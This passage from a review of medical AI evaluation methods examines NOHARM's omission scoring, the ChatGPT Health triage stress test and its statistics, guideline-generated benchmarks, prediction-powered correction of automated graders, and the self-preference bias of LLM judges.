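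Disputed cases are hard to score fairly, which is a good reason to leave them out. If one specialist would start a drug and another would wait, a rubric that penalizes either choice measures agreement with whoever wrote it. But doctors ask for second opinions when they are unsure, so a tool that provides them will receive many disputed questions. The right response may be to explain the disagreement or suggest an examination that would resolve it, and few NOHARM cases can give credit for doing so.

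Leaving out disputed cases could change the measured failure rate considerably. Suppose 30% of real consultations are disputed, and a system gives dangerous advice in 5% of the clear ones and 15% of the disputed ones. Its overall failure rate would be 8%, but its rate on a test made only of clear cases would be 5%. The system might instead do better on disputed cases, where more than one answer is acceptable. An evaluator could find out by keeping the rejected cases as a separate set and asking reviewers to mark only what nearly everyone would consider dangerous.

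### One hospital system and few emergencies

Every case came from Stanford, an academic centre where an MRI scan or a rare blood test is easier to get than in a rural clinic. Wu and colleagues tried to limit the effect of this by assigning reviewers from different institutions to the same case and removing advice that made sense only at Stanford. This helps with the recommendations, but the cases still leave out patients who never reach such a centre. The researchers concede that the ratings reflect how academic medical centres practise. The raters also considered only medical harm to the patient, so a plan full of expensive tests could score well if none of them was dangerous.

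Most of the cases are also low in acuity, meaning that the patient is not in immediate danger. A doctor whose patient is having a stroke calls an ambulance instead of writing to a neurologist, so a good score on NOHARM is no evidence that a system would recognise the stroke. Wu and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to hospital inpatients or to straightforward primary care visits. They defend the cases as similar to questions that physicians already ask AI. This seems plausible for the ten specialties included, but psychiatry, paediatrics and obstetrics are missing.

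It is still surprising that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of such low-acuity cases. The physicians' preference for clinically significant consultations probably raised this figure. If so, the systems' failure rates are also higher than they would be in a random sample of consultations. Excluding disputed cases would lower those rates, and nobody has measured either effect.

### Are omissions over-counted?

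Wu and colleagues treated most actions as independent, although they acknowledge that real medical decisions are linked. This can inflate the number of omissions. A careful doctor might order a blood test and wait for the result before deciding on treatment, but if the list includes both the test and the treatment as appropriate actions, the missing treatment can count as an omission. A system that gets the diagnosis wrong may also leave out four related actions, and that one mistake would be counted as four errors. The share of cases with a severe error avoids this second problem because it counts each case once.

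The systems also get only one chance to answer. In practice, the primary care doctor could ask a follow-up question, or would order an obvious test without being told. The length of the answer matters too. General-purpose models did better when the prompt encouraged complete recommendations, which suggests that some of their omissions were due to brevity rather than a lack of knowledge. The clinical tools did worse with that prompt.

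The fixed list probably adds to the imbalance. It contains the appropriate actions a system should mention, so the grader can detect any that are missing. But a harmful recommendation counts only if one of the eight models happened to suggest something similar when the list was made. The figure of more than 80% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Even so, omissions are more than an artefact of the scoring. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which omissions were also the main source of serious errors in ordinary medical care. In the first version of their study, the models that recommended least were not the safest. GPT-5 tended to recommend little and became safer when the prompt led it to recommend more, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot, became less safe. A doctor reading a plan can question a strange drug but may well not notice that a necessary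 test is missing. A safety test that checked only for dangerous advice would have missed most of the severe errors that NOHARM found.

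## ChatGPT Health: doctors write cases to find dangerous triage advice

NOHARM contains few emergencies, and the 45 Berlin cases, sampled from patients' own posts, contain two. To test whether a chatbot sends people to hospital in time, an evaluator has to write emergency cases. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote them for ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT for medical questions that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. The team, based mainly at Mount Sinai in New York, ran its main test from 9 to 11 January. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer asked them to present it as a stress test because it was unclear whether OpenAI meant the product for true emergencies.

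### Sixteen versions of every patient

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gives only symptoms and history, and the other adds findings such as laboratory values and vital signs. Three physicians on the team chose the right advice for each vignette from four levels of urgency: staying at home (A), an appointment in the coming weeks (B), a doctor within 24–48 hours (C) or the emergency department at once (D). Half the vignettes have one right answer. The other half are edge cases, for which the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels. The physicians agreed closely (kappa 0.90), but one of them had compiled the guidelines all three used.

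Each of the 60 vignettes came in 16 versions, giving 960 responses. The versions covered every combination of four factors with two options each. The patient was a man or a woman, white or Black, with or without a remark from someone close ("My friend said it's nothing serious"), and with or without an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance or no transport.

This is a factorial design, an experiment that tests every combination of factors. Each vignette has eight versions with the remark and eight without, and the two groups match exactly in illness, sex, race and obstacles. If the advice differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the remark caused the difference. In real messages these factors tend to occur together, since people without insurance may also wait longer and be sicker by the time they write.

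The design also needs fewer responses, because each of the four comparisons uses the same 16. A researcher who changed one factor at a time would need 40 responses per vignette to get eight with and eight without each factor. Testing all combinations can show whether two factors matter only together, for example if a friend's reassurance changed the advice for women but not for men.

### Two illnesses behind the 52%

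For the vignettes with one right answer, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale.

| Right answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| B: within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| C: within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| D: emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

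The 51.6% in the bottom row, which made the headlines, is the share of responses about emergencies (33 of 64) in which ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. But most of its errors in this half of the test (119 of 162) were to advise more urgent care than the patient needed.

The four emergency vignettes cover only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. After a reviewer questioned this small number, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis, and a tear in the body's main artery. They ran these on 27 January, possibly with a different version of the model. The undertriage counts are in the study's supplement.

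| Emergency | With test findings | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (OPB, 2026), Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said the chatbot struggled when there was an "element of time", meaning it misjudged how long a patient could wait.

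### What the doctors had to know

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using his inhaler four times, but he can still speak in full sentences. In the version with findings, the carbon dioxide in his blood is 46 mmHg, barely above the normal range. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so even a slightly raised value suggests that he is tiring and could soon stop breathing adequately. ChatGPT Health flagged the value as an early sign of poor ventilation, but then treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. A case writer has to know that the carbon dioxide value matters more than how the patient seems.

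In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, which can kill. The patient is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who is thirsty, slightly sick and able to keep down sips of water. His blood tests already show ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health often recognised it as early or mild ketoacidosis, but five of its 16 responses still advised waiting, partly because his potassium and kidney function were normal. Doctors treat even mild ketoacidosis as an emergency because it can worsen quickly.

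The case writer also has to know which wrong answers do harm. Someone without medical training might well accept the responsible-sounding advice "See a doctor within 24–48 hours" for both patients. For a 24-year-old with a mild sore throat, that advice leads to an unnecessary appointment. ChatGPT Health gave him this advice in 13 of 16 responses when he reported only his symptoms, and never when he also reported a negative strep test and a normal blood count.

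Case writers who lack this knowledge, or don't use it, tend to produce textbook cases. For *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) first had language models write 17 scenarios under a physician's direction. Their ketoacidosis patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting, with rapid breathing and fruity-smelling breath. Five leading models recognised this emergency in all 125 trials, but that result is little evidence of how they would handle cases that look milder.

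Another way to use medical knowledge is to write dangerous and harmless cases that resemble each other. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) covers ten emergencies, such as a twisted testicle. For each, it includes some vignettes that need emergency care and some that do not, so a model cannot succeed by reacting to the name of a disease. Some vignettes include reassuring wording or a mistaken relative.

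Doctors can also invent plausible bad advice. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), models received 61 difficult published cases together with a colleague's opinion. In one condition, the opinion omitted the correct diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest. Clinicians graded the potential harm of each step. On average, the models repeated 58% of the mildly harmful steps and 32% of those that could cause death. Counting only steps that a model recommended in more than half of 20 repeated runs reduced the 32% to about 5%.

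None of these studies had laypeople write cases for comparison, so they show that doctors can find such failures, but not that other people would have missed them.

### A friend's opinion

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to an early suggestion. In the edge cases, ChatGPT Health's advice shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a friend's or relative's remark and in 32 of 240 with one. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), while the raw counts give about 4.5. The published figure comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same vignette, and such models give higher ratios when some vignettes shift much more easily than others.

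The abstract attributes this effect to family or friends who minimised the symptoms, but according to the methods section, some remarks were false alarms. There were 40 shifts, 32 of them after a remark. Of the 40, 21 were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Among the urgent and emergency vignettes with one right answer, undertriage was slightly less common with a remark (15 of 112 responses) than without (20 of 112), a difference that could be due to chance. The test therefore shows that a remark can change a borderline decision, but not that remarks made ChatGPT Health miss more emergencies.

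Another model did seem to miss them for this reason. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 16 versions of the ketoacidosis vignette that omitted test findings. It recommended emergency care in all eight versions that had no remark, but in only one of the eight that included a remark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16.

Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect on ChatGPT Health's advice, but the test could have missed a fairly large effect. The interval for the difference in undertriage between Black and white patients runs from about −8 to +14 percentage points. In the ketoacidosis vignette with test findings, ChatGPT Health undertriaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. Even with equal treatment, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 28% of the time.

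### The crisis banner

ChatGPT can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to a US suicide helpline. One vignette described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 that also reported normal blood tests. Normal blood tests do not lower a person's risk of suicide, so this looked like a serious and specific fault.

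The explanation did not hold up when the researchers tested more cases at a reviewer's request. They added five scenarios to the original two, for 224 responses in total. The banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes. For a patient whose antidepressants had failed, it appeared in all 16 versions with test findings and in seven of the 16 without, the reverse of the first pattern.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the banner appeared more reliably for patients who had no method in mind than for those who did, but the evidence for this is weak. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 23 of 96 responses when the patient had no method in mind and in 16 of 96 when the patient had one, and each total comes from a single scenario. The finding that the banner appeared erratically is much better supported, since ten of the vignettes never triggered it.

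Models' written responses have similar gaps. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, 12 of 30 ChatGPT responses to crisis cases contained everything the evaluators required, compared with eight of 30 for Google's Gemini and four of 30 for the Chinese chatbot Doubao. Evaluators who connect directly to the language model will not see the banner, because it is part of the product.

### Why 960 responses are not 960 cases

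A peer reviewer objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations hardly affect its output, and the researchers agreed. The problem is bigger when the responses to each vignette are more similar.

Suppose each vignette has m responses, the result of each has variance σ², and any two results from the same vignette have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the vignette's average:

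(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the responses were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/m. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is called the design effect, and it is the same correction that applied to NOHARM's variants. With m = 16 and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, so the 960 responses provide about as much information as 113 independent ones.

| Correlation within a vignette | Design effect | Effective number of responses |
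|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 960 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 384 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 113 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 74 |
| 1 | 16 | 60 |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but for the emergencies the published counts of 13, 15, 5 and 0 misses in 16 responses per vignette give an estimate of about 0.62. The design effect is then about 10.3, so the 64 responses carry about as much information as six independent ones. Three misses in six gives an exact 95% interval for the miss rate of 12% to 88%. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the two asthma vignettes as unrelated patients.

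The same caution applies to the 128 correct responses on textbook emergencies, which come from eight vignettes. If each vignette counts as one case, eight cases without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 31%.

The correlation helps when comparing versions, because differences between illnesses cancel out when the same patient appears in both groups. The difference between the average of eight responses with a remark and eight without has a variance of (σ²/4) × (1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. The design was therefore well suited to studying remarks and race, but poor for estimating how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies.

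### One letter or a conversation

An OpenAI spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". She has a point, because the prompt told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message and to answer with one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question.

Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that complete, well-organised information should make the task easier, so results with real patients are unlikely to be better. This is plausible but far from certain, because in their own data ChatGPT Health missed ketoacidosis five times when the case included blood tests and never when they were left out. An Oxford experiment found that real users also affect results in other ways.

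Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the format directly. They took the basic version of all 60 vignettes, rewrote each as a patient might phrase it, and had a second physician check the rewrites. Six newer models then answered in four formats. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health because they could not get it in Australia. Two language models sorted the free-text answers into the four levels. The table gives the results for the four emergency vignettes.

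| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 20.8% |

There were more misses in free text, although OpenAI's objection suggests there would be fewer. However, all the free-text misses counted as level C, and many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test findings, the models typically recommended checking glucose and ketones at once and going to the emergency department if they were high or the patient could not check. The four-level scale has no level for such conditional advice. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question.

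Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the miss rate depends heavily on how it is measured. That seems right, but it does not show that the models give safe advice. The models did badly on the asthma vignette without test findings in every format, recommending emergency care in at most four of 12 responses. The critics also use the same four vignettes, so their percentages are about as imprecise as the original ones. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it. In an earlier version of their paper, they argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they now say that this is not true in general.

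Their strongest objection is about which answers count as correct. The physician who reviewed the models' responses did not agree that the asthma patient needed an emergency department, since the patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses. The version without findings also omits the carbon dioxide value, the best evidence of danger, but keeps the same label. Without that vignette, ChatGPT Health's miss rate falls from 52% to 38% (18 of 48), and without either asthma vignette it falls to 16% (5 of 32). Three doctors based the label on asthma guidelines, so one doctor's disagreement does not overturn it, but the 52% figure depends heavily on the judgement that this patient needed an emergency department.

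Letting a model ask questions may help less than OpenAI suggests. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) took six models through conversations between triage nurses and patients, and asked for a decision at five points. The models relied too much on the patient's opening complaint and too little on what came later. A fairer test of ChatGPT Health would script the patient's replies in advance and score the final advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment.

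### Newer models

OpenAI has since replaced the small model that ChatGPT Health used in January. Its June post says that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, and that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in its answers than in answers from older models or other physicians. Neither that post nor the July launch announcement gives a miss rate for emergencies.

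Independent results vary by illness. In the urology test by Cai and colleagues, which set no answer format, GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models recommended hospital for all 25 emergencies in every run. The lowest rate was 93%, for Claude Opus 4.8. However, 3.1% of all responses contained a dangerous error, such as unsafe advice on self-treatment, which a triage letter alone would not reveal. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on lung problems, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates are well below 52%, but the cases differ, so the comparison cannot show how much the models have improved.

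### What 52% says about real emergencies

The 52% miss rate is the average for the only two of the 30 scenarios that the physicians labelled as clear emergencies. Both patients seem less ill than they are, whereas the four textbook emergencies added later have unmistakable symptoms. Pooling all six would have given a miss rate of 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real use, because the researchers did not choose the six illnesses in proportion to how often they occur.

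Suppose ChatGPT Health misses 52% of deceptive emergencies and no obvious ones. It would then miss about 5% of all emergencies if one in ten is deceptive, and 26% if half are. People mostly call an ambulance when the danger is obvious, so deceptive emergencies could make up an unusually large share of those that reach a chatbot. That would make these vignettes more relevant than the rarity of deceptive emergencies suggests, even if, as a reviewer argued, emergencies are unlikely to be the main use because people would call an ambulance instead.

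The 52% also counts only emergencies. ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 9.0% of all 480 responses where there was one right answer. That is within the 2% to 17.2% range in the review of triage tools mentioned earlier, where most rates cover patients at every level of urgency. In one study in that review, 14 of 126 assessments were not urgent enough, but none of them involved life-threatening symptoms.

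Deciding whether a product is safe enough requires many more emergency cases than four vignettes, and a limit on the miss rate set in advance. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* tested a health assistant on 406 urgent cases and required the upper end of the 95% interval for its miss rate to be below 5%. That allowed about 11 missed cases, but the assistant missed 28 (6.9%) and failed.

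## Guideline-based testing: 3,200 generated cases and 200 for physicians

Doctors need a long time to write hundreds of cases by hand, but much of the knowledge they use, such as which tests to order and which treatment to try first, is already published in guidelines and reference works. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), almost all at Google, used language models to turn *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference doctors consult while they work, into more than 32,000 test cases. They used 354 US articles, most of which cover one condition each, and 82 international versions.

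### From reference articles to test cases

Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, first sorts the contents of each article into four categories: competing diagnoses, investigations, complications and treatment. For treatment, it builds a decision tree. In the tree for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, one branch leads from an unstable patient to an electric shock that resets the rhythm. Another leads from a stable outpatient to drugs that slow the heart and prevent clots. Fixed rules check each tree for loops and missing treatments. A model also compares every entry with the article and counts any drug, dose or test that the article does not mention as an error, even if it is medically correct.

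For each treatment path, diagnosis, test or complication, the model then writes two to four cases, including standard, atypical, borderline and high-acuity presentations. One case might resemble the condition but turn out to be something else. Each case comes with an open question about what to do and a reference answer based on the article. Rules remove any mention of a guideline, and a model checks the case against both the extracted path and the original article. If a case fails, the model rewrites it, up to five times.

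This produced 32,621 cases without a warning. The researchers sampled 3,200 of them for the benchmark, 800 per category, and a separate 200 for physicians, 50 per category. Specialists did not write or audit the individual cases, so nearly all the medical knowledge in the selection comes from the articles.

The same method can also produce stress tests. The researchers compared older and newer editions, found 140 topics on which the advice had changed in substance, and generated 630 cases in which the old advice would be wrong. A doctor would have to know both editions in detail to write such cases by hand. Without help, the models followed the new advice in an average of 70.9% of these cases. In another 731 pairs, US and international advice differed, and the models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the US versions.

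### How well the grader agreed with physicians

Gemini 3.8 Flash grades each plan against the reference answer on a four-level scale. An adherent plan matches the recommendation or is an acceptable alternative. A minor deviation is safe but not ideal, a moderate one is clinically significant, and a major one could cause severe harm, for example through an unsafe dose. The main score is the share of adherent plans.

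Nine primary care physicians rated an AI-written plan for each of the 200 cases, with one physician per case. The grader gave the same rating in 178 cases (89%), but a grader that called every plan adherent would have agreed in 158 (79%). Cohen's kappa works out to about 0.67. Physicians found fault with 42 plans, and the grader rated 13 of those adherent.

Even this agreement is probably overstated. The physicians confirmed or changed an early version of the grader's rating, so their own ratings may have stayed close to it. The researchers then adjusted the grader's instructions to fit the physicians' ratings on the same 200 cases.

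| Adherent plans on the 3,200 cases | Model alone | With web search and four drafts combined | With the relevant excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 71.6% | 74.5% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.8% | 79.7% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 84.6% | 96.2% |

Newer models did better, and an excerpt from the right article helped more than searching the web. Models did worse on investigations and treatment than on diagnosis and complications. Major deviations made up 0.2% to 0.9% of plans in every set-up. Safety testers would care most about that figure, but it has the weakest support, because the physicians rated only one of the 200 plans as a major deviation. The grader caught it, but one case is very little evidence of how many it would miss.

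The physicians also wrote their own plans, then revised them after seeing the AI's. The grader rated 50.5% of the original plans and 70.0% of the revised plans as adherent, compared with 81.5% of the AI's plans. On specialist cases, the adherent share of the physicians' plans rose from 30.2% to 60.4% after revision.

The low starting score does not mean half of these doctors' decisions are bad. More than half the cases belonged in a hospital or with a specialist. Doctors also write short notes and spread tests over several visits, whereas a model can easily list every conceivable test, and omissions lower the score more than unnecessary tests do. No comparison group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look.

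### What it means to cover a guideline

Coverage of a guideline is the share of its recommendations that at least one case tests. Evaluators can count it exactly, which they cannot do for the problems of all future patients. Each item in the Google project produced at most four cases, so the pool of 32,621 must come from more than 8,000 items, and the 3,200 sampled cases can test at most 39% of them. To cover every item, an evaluator would have to draw at least one case from each.

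*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) used more human review to test a system that follows nurses' telephone triage guidelines. Each guideline lists questions from the most to the least urgent, and the first "yes" determines the advice. The guidelines' publisher supplied 566 cases, each built to test one question. A language model drafted them, one nurse editor revised them and a second reviewed them independently. Five triage nurses then validated the cases that remained.

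The system gave the right advice in 95% of these cases, compared with 47% for the same language model without the guidelines. The system's accuracy was only 58% on 37 of Semigran's vignettes and 41% on 43 vignettes from another study. Clinical experts thought many of the outside vignettes lacked the detail needed for a decision, so a nurse would have had to ask another question. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that testing a system on cases made from the guidelines it follows is circular.

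The Google cases have a similar bias because the checks require each case to contain enough detail to settle every decision along its path, and real patients often leave out that detail. The checks also reject cases in which something in the patient's history would make the reference answer unsafe or point to another branch. This keeps the scoring fair but removes many of the patients for whom following the guideline would be a mistake.

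Patients with several illnesses are the largest group at risk of being left out. The pipeline includes a second illness when an article discusses it, for example as a reason to avoid a drug. But it never combines two articles whose recommendations conflict, such as one that calls for a drug and another that warns against it. The 354 US articles form 62,481 possible pairs, almost twice the number of cases in the pool. Most pairs would be medically uninteresting, so doctors would have to pick the combinations that are common or dangerous.

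Conflicts between guidelines appear only in simplified form, because the regional cases tell the model the country, which determines the right answer. A patient whose problem has no guideline, such as months of dizziness with normal tests, cannot appear. The benchmark gives each category 800 cases, without population weights like those for Germany's 116117 service, so its average does not estimate performance on any real group of patients.

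### Correcting 3,200 automatic grades with 200 physician grades

The Google team used the physicians' ratings to adjust the grader's instructions. Evaluators can also use such ratings to correct the final score, with a method called prediction-powered inference. Let fᵢ be 1 if the grader calls plan i adherent and 0 if not, and let yᵢ be the physician's verdict on the same scale. The corrected score is

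(average of fᵢ over the 3,200 cases) + (average of yᵢ − fᵢ over the 200 reviewed cases).

The first term uses the large sample, and the second removes the grader's average error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is correct on average, no matter how poor the grader is, if both samples come from the same population. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that extra automatic grades make the estimate less variable. However, only the expert sample reveals the grader's systematic error.

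The published numbers allow this correction for Gemini 3 Flash with web search and four combined drafts, the set-up whose plans the physicians rated. The grader rated 79.7% of its plans adherent on the 3,200 cases. On the 200 reviewed cases, the grader passed 163 plans and the physicians passed 158, an average difference of −5/200, or −2.5 percentage points. The corrected score is therefore 79.7 − 2.5 = 77.2%.

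To find the uncertainty, we need to know how much the differences vary. The physician was stricter than the grader in 13 cases (a difference of −1), more lenient in eight (+1), and in agreement in 179 (0). The variance is therefore 21/200 − 0.025² = 0.104, and the standard error of the average difference is √(0.104/200), or 2.28 points. The published interval for the 3,200 automatic grades implies a standard error of 0.59 points. The two samples are separate, so the variances add:

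√(0.59² + 2.28²) = 2.36 points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.6 points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 automatic grades alone | 79.7% | 78.6% to 80.9% |
| 200 physician grades alone | 79.0% | 73.4% to 84.6% |
| Automatic grades with correction | 77.2% | 72.6% to 81.9% |

The automatic grades alone give by far the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the grader's mistakes. The corrected interval is somewhat narrower than the one from the 200 physician grades alone. It is about as wide as 300 physician grades would give, so the 3,200 automatic grades added about as much precision as 100 more physician reviews.

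Generating more cases would hardly help. Grading all 32,621 cases would reduce the margin of error only from 4.6 to 4.5 points, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 physician reviews. Halving the margin would take about 1,000 reviews.

A refinement described in *PPI++* (2023) gives the automatic grades less influence when they are less informative:

(average of yᵢ over the 200) + λ × (average of fᵢ over the 3,200 − average of fᵢ over the 200).

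Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the automatic grades. The best value here is about 0.66, which gives 77.8% with a margin of 4.3 points. Choosing λ this way is essentially never worse than using the physicians' grades alone.

### When the correction is valid

Above all, the evaluator must draw the reviewed cases at random, with known probabilities, from the same population as the rest. If physicians choose cases that interest them, or skip long ones, the grader's average error on those cases may differ from its error elsewhere, and the evaluator cannot calculate by how much. It helps that the two Google samples have the same balance of categories, but 200 cases cannot cover all of several hundred articles, so the reviewed set may lack topics on which the grader is unusually poor.

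The grader must also treat both samples alike. In the Google study, the 200 ratings are the middle result of five grading runs, while each plan for the 3,200 cases was graded once. This probably matters little, since repeat runs agreed 98.5% of the time. More seriously, the researchers tuned the grader on the 200 reviewed cases, so its error is probably smaller on those cases than on new ones. The 77.2% therefore illustrates the method but is not a reliable estimate of the model's performance.

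The simplest remedy is to tune the grader on some reviewed cases and measure its error on others. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a less wasteful method for predictors trained on the expert data. An evaluator could adapt it by splitting the 200 cases into five groups of 40, tuning five versions of the grader on 160 cases each, and testing each version on the remaining 40. The physicians should also give their ratings before they see the grader's.

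The physicians' ratings must also be right. If the physicians and the grader overlook the same dangerous interaction, the difference between their ratings is zero and the correction leaves the mistake in place. The formula also can't make up for patients missing from the test, because it corrects the score only for the population of generated cases.

### Which answers physicians should read

If the grader finds a severe error in 20 of the 3,200 answers, a random sample of 200 will include only about one of them. Physicians could instead read all 20, along with many of the answers that the grader scores differently on repeated runs and a few of the rest. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) lists several such designs, including ones that base each case's chance of review on the grader's uncertainty or account for the cost of expert time.

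Suppose the physicians review 200 answers in this way and find the following numbers of severe errors.

| Grader's verdict | Answers | Reviewed | Chance of review | Severe errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe error | 20 | 20 | 1 | 15 |
| Runs disagree | 300 | 90 | 0.3 | 3 |
| No severe error | 2,880 | 90 | 0.031 | 0 |

The physicians found severe errors in 9% of the answers they read, but they deliberately read the worst ones. The evaluator can undo this with the same kind of weights as for HealthBench Professional's difficult cases, dividing each difference by the case's chance of review, πᵢ:

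(Σfᵢ + Σ(yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ) ÷ 3,200.

The first sum covers all 3,200 answers and the second only the reviewed ones. Here fᵢ and yᵢ are 1 for a severe error, and the grader's final verdicts include no severe errors among the 300 disputed answers. The grader's total is 20. The physicians reject five of those, which subtracts 5, and the three severe errors they find among the disputed answers add 3/0.3 = 10. The estimate is 25 severe errors in 3,200 answers, or 0.8%.

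The bottom row shows why physicians must also read answers that look fine. By the rule of three, finding no severe errors in 90 answers is compatible with a rate of up to 3.3%, or about 96 severe errors among the 2,880. One severe error among the 90 would have counted as 32 and more than doubled the estimate. If physicians read only the suspicious answers, the rest would have no chance of review, so the formula could not correct for errors the grader had missed.

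Choosing cases this way may do very little to improve the estimate of an ordinary average. In the Google data, the grader misjudged 8% of the plans it passed and 22% of those it marked down. The best division of 200 reviews between these two groups would lower the variance of the correction by only about 3% compared with dividing them in proportion to group size. Reviewing more of the suspicious answers is useful mainly for finding dangerous errors.

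### Graders that favour their own answers

The correction also depends on whose answers the physicians reviewed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

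All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the names evidently does not prevent this preference, and revealing them slightly reduced it. Removing the rubric made almost no difference. The models may be responding to a familiar style or to the kinds of evidence they prefer. Physicians have not yet finished rating the answers, so in some cases a model may have been right to prefer its own.

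A model can favour its own answers in rankings without inflating their scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other models did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, presumably because it marks strictly in general. Evaluators therefore have to measure the error in a grader's scores for its own model, because they cannot assume those scores are too high.

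To see how this affects the correction, suppose a grader overrates its own model by six points and a rival model by one.

| | Grader's own model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| True share of adherent plans | 78% | 80% |
| Grader's score | 84% | 81% |
| Both corrected with the rival's reviews | 83% | 80% |
| Each corrected with its own reviews | 78% | 80% |

Subtracting the same number from both scores leaves the worse model three points ahead. The better model leads only when reviewers check each model's answers separately.

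Other ways of sharing a correction can make the comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested a method that divides by a measure of how well the grader distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so a poor grader magnifies any mismatch between models. On a set of biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another. With a shared correction, the method estimated that it was 22 or 33 points less accurate, depending on the grader, and both intervals excluded zero.

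Separate corrections require many reviews. With 200 reviews per model and errors like those in the Google data, the margin on the difference between two models would be about 6.5 points if the errors are independent, too wide to confirm the rival's two-point lead. Ansari and colleagues recommend using graders from several model families and reporting each one's results separately, which would at least show whether the ranking depends on the grader.

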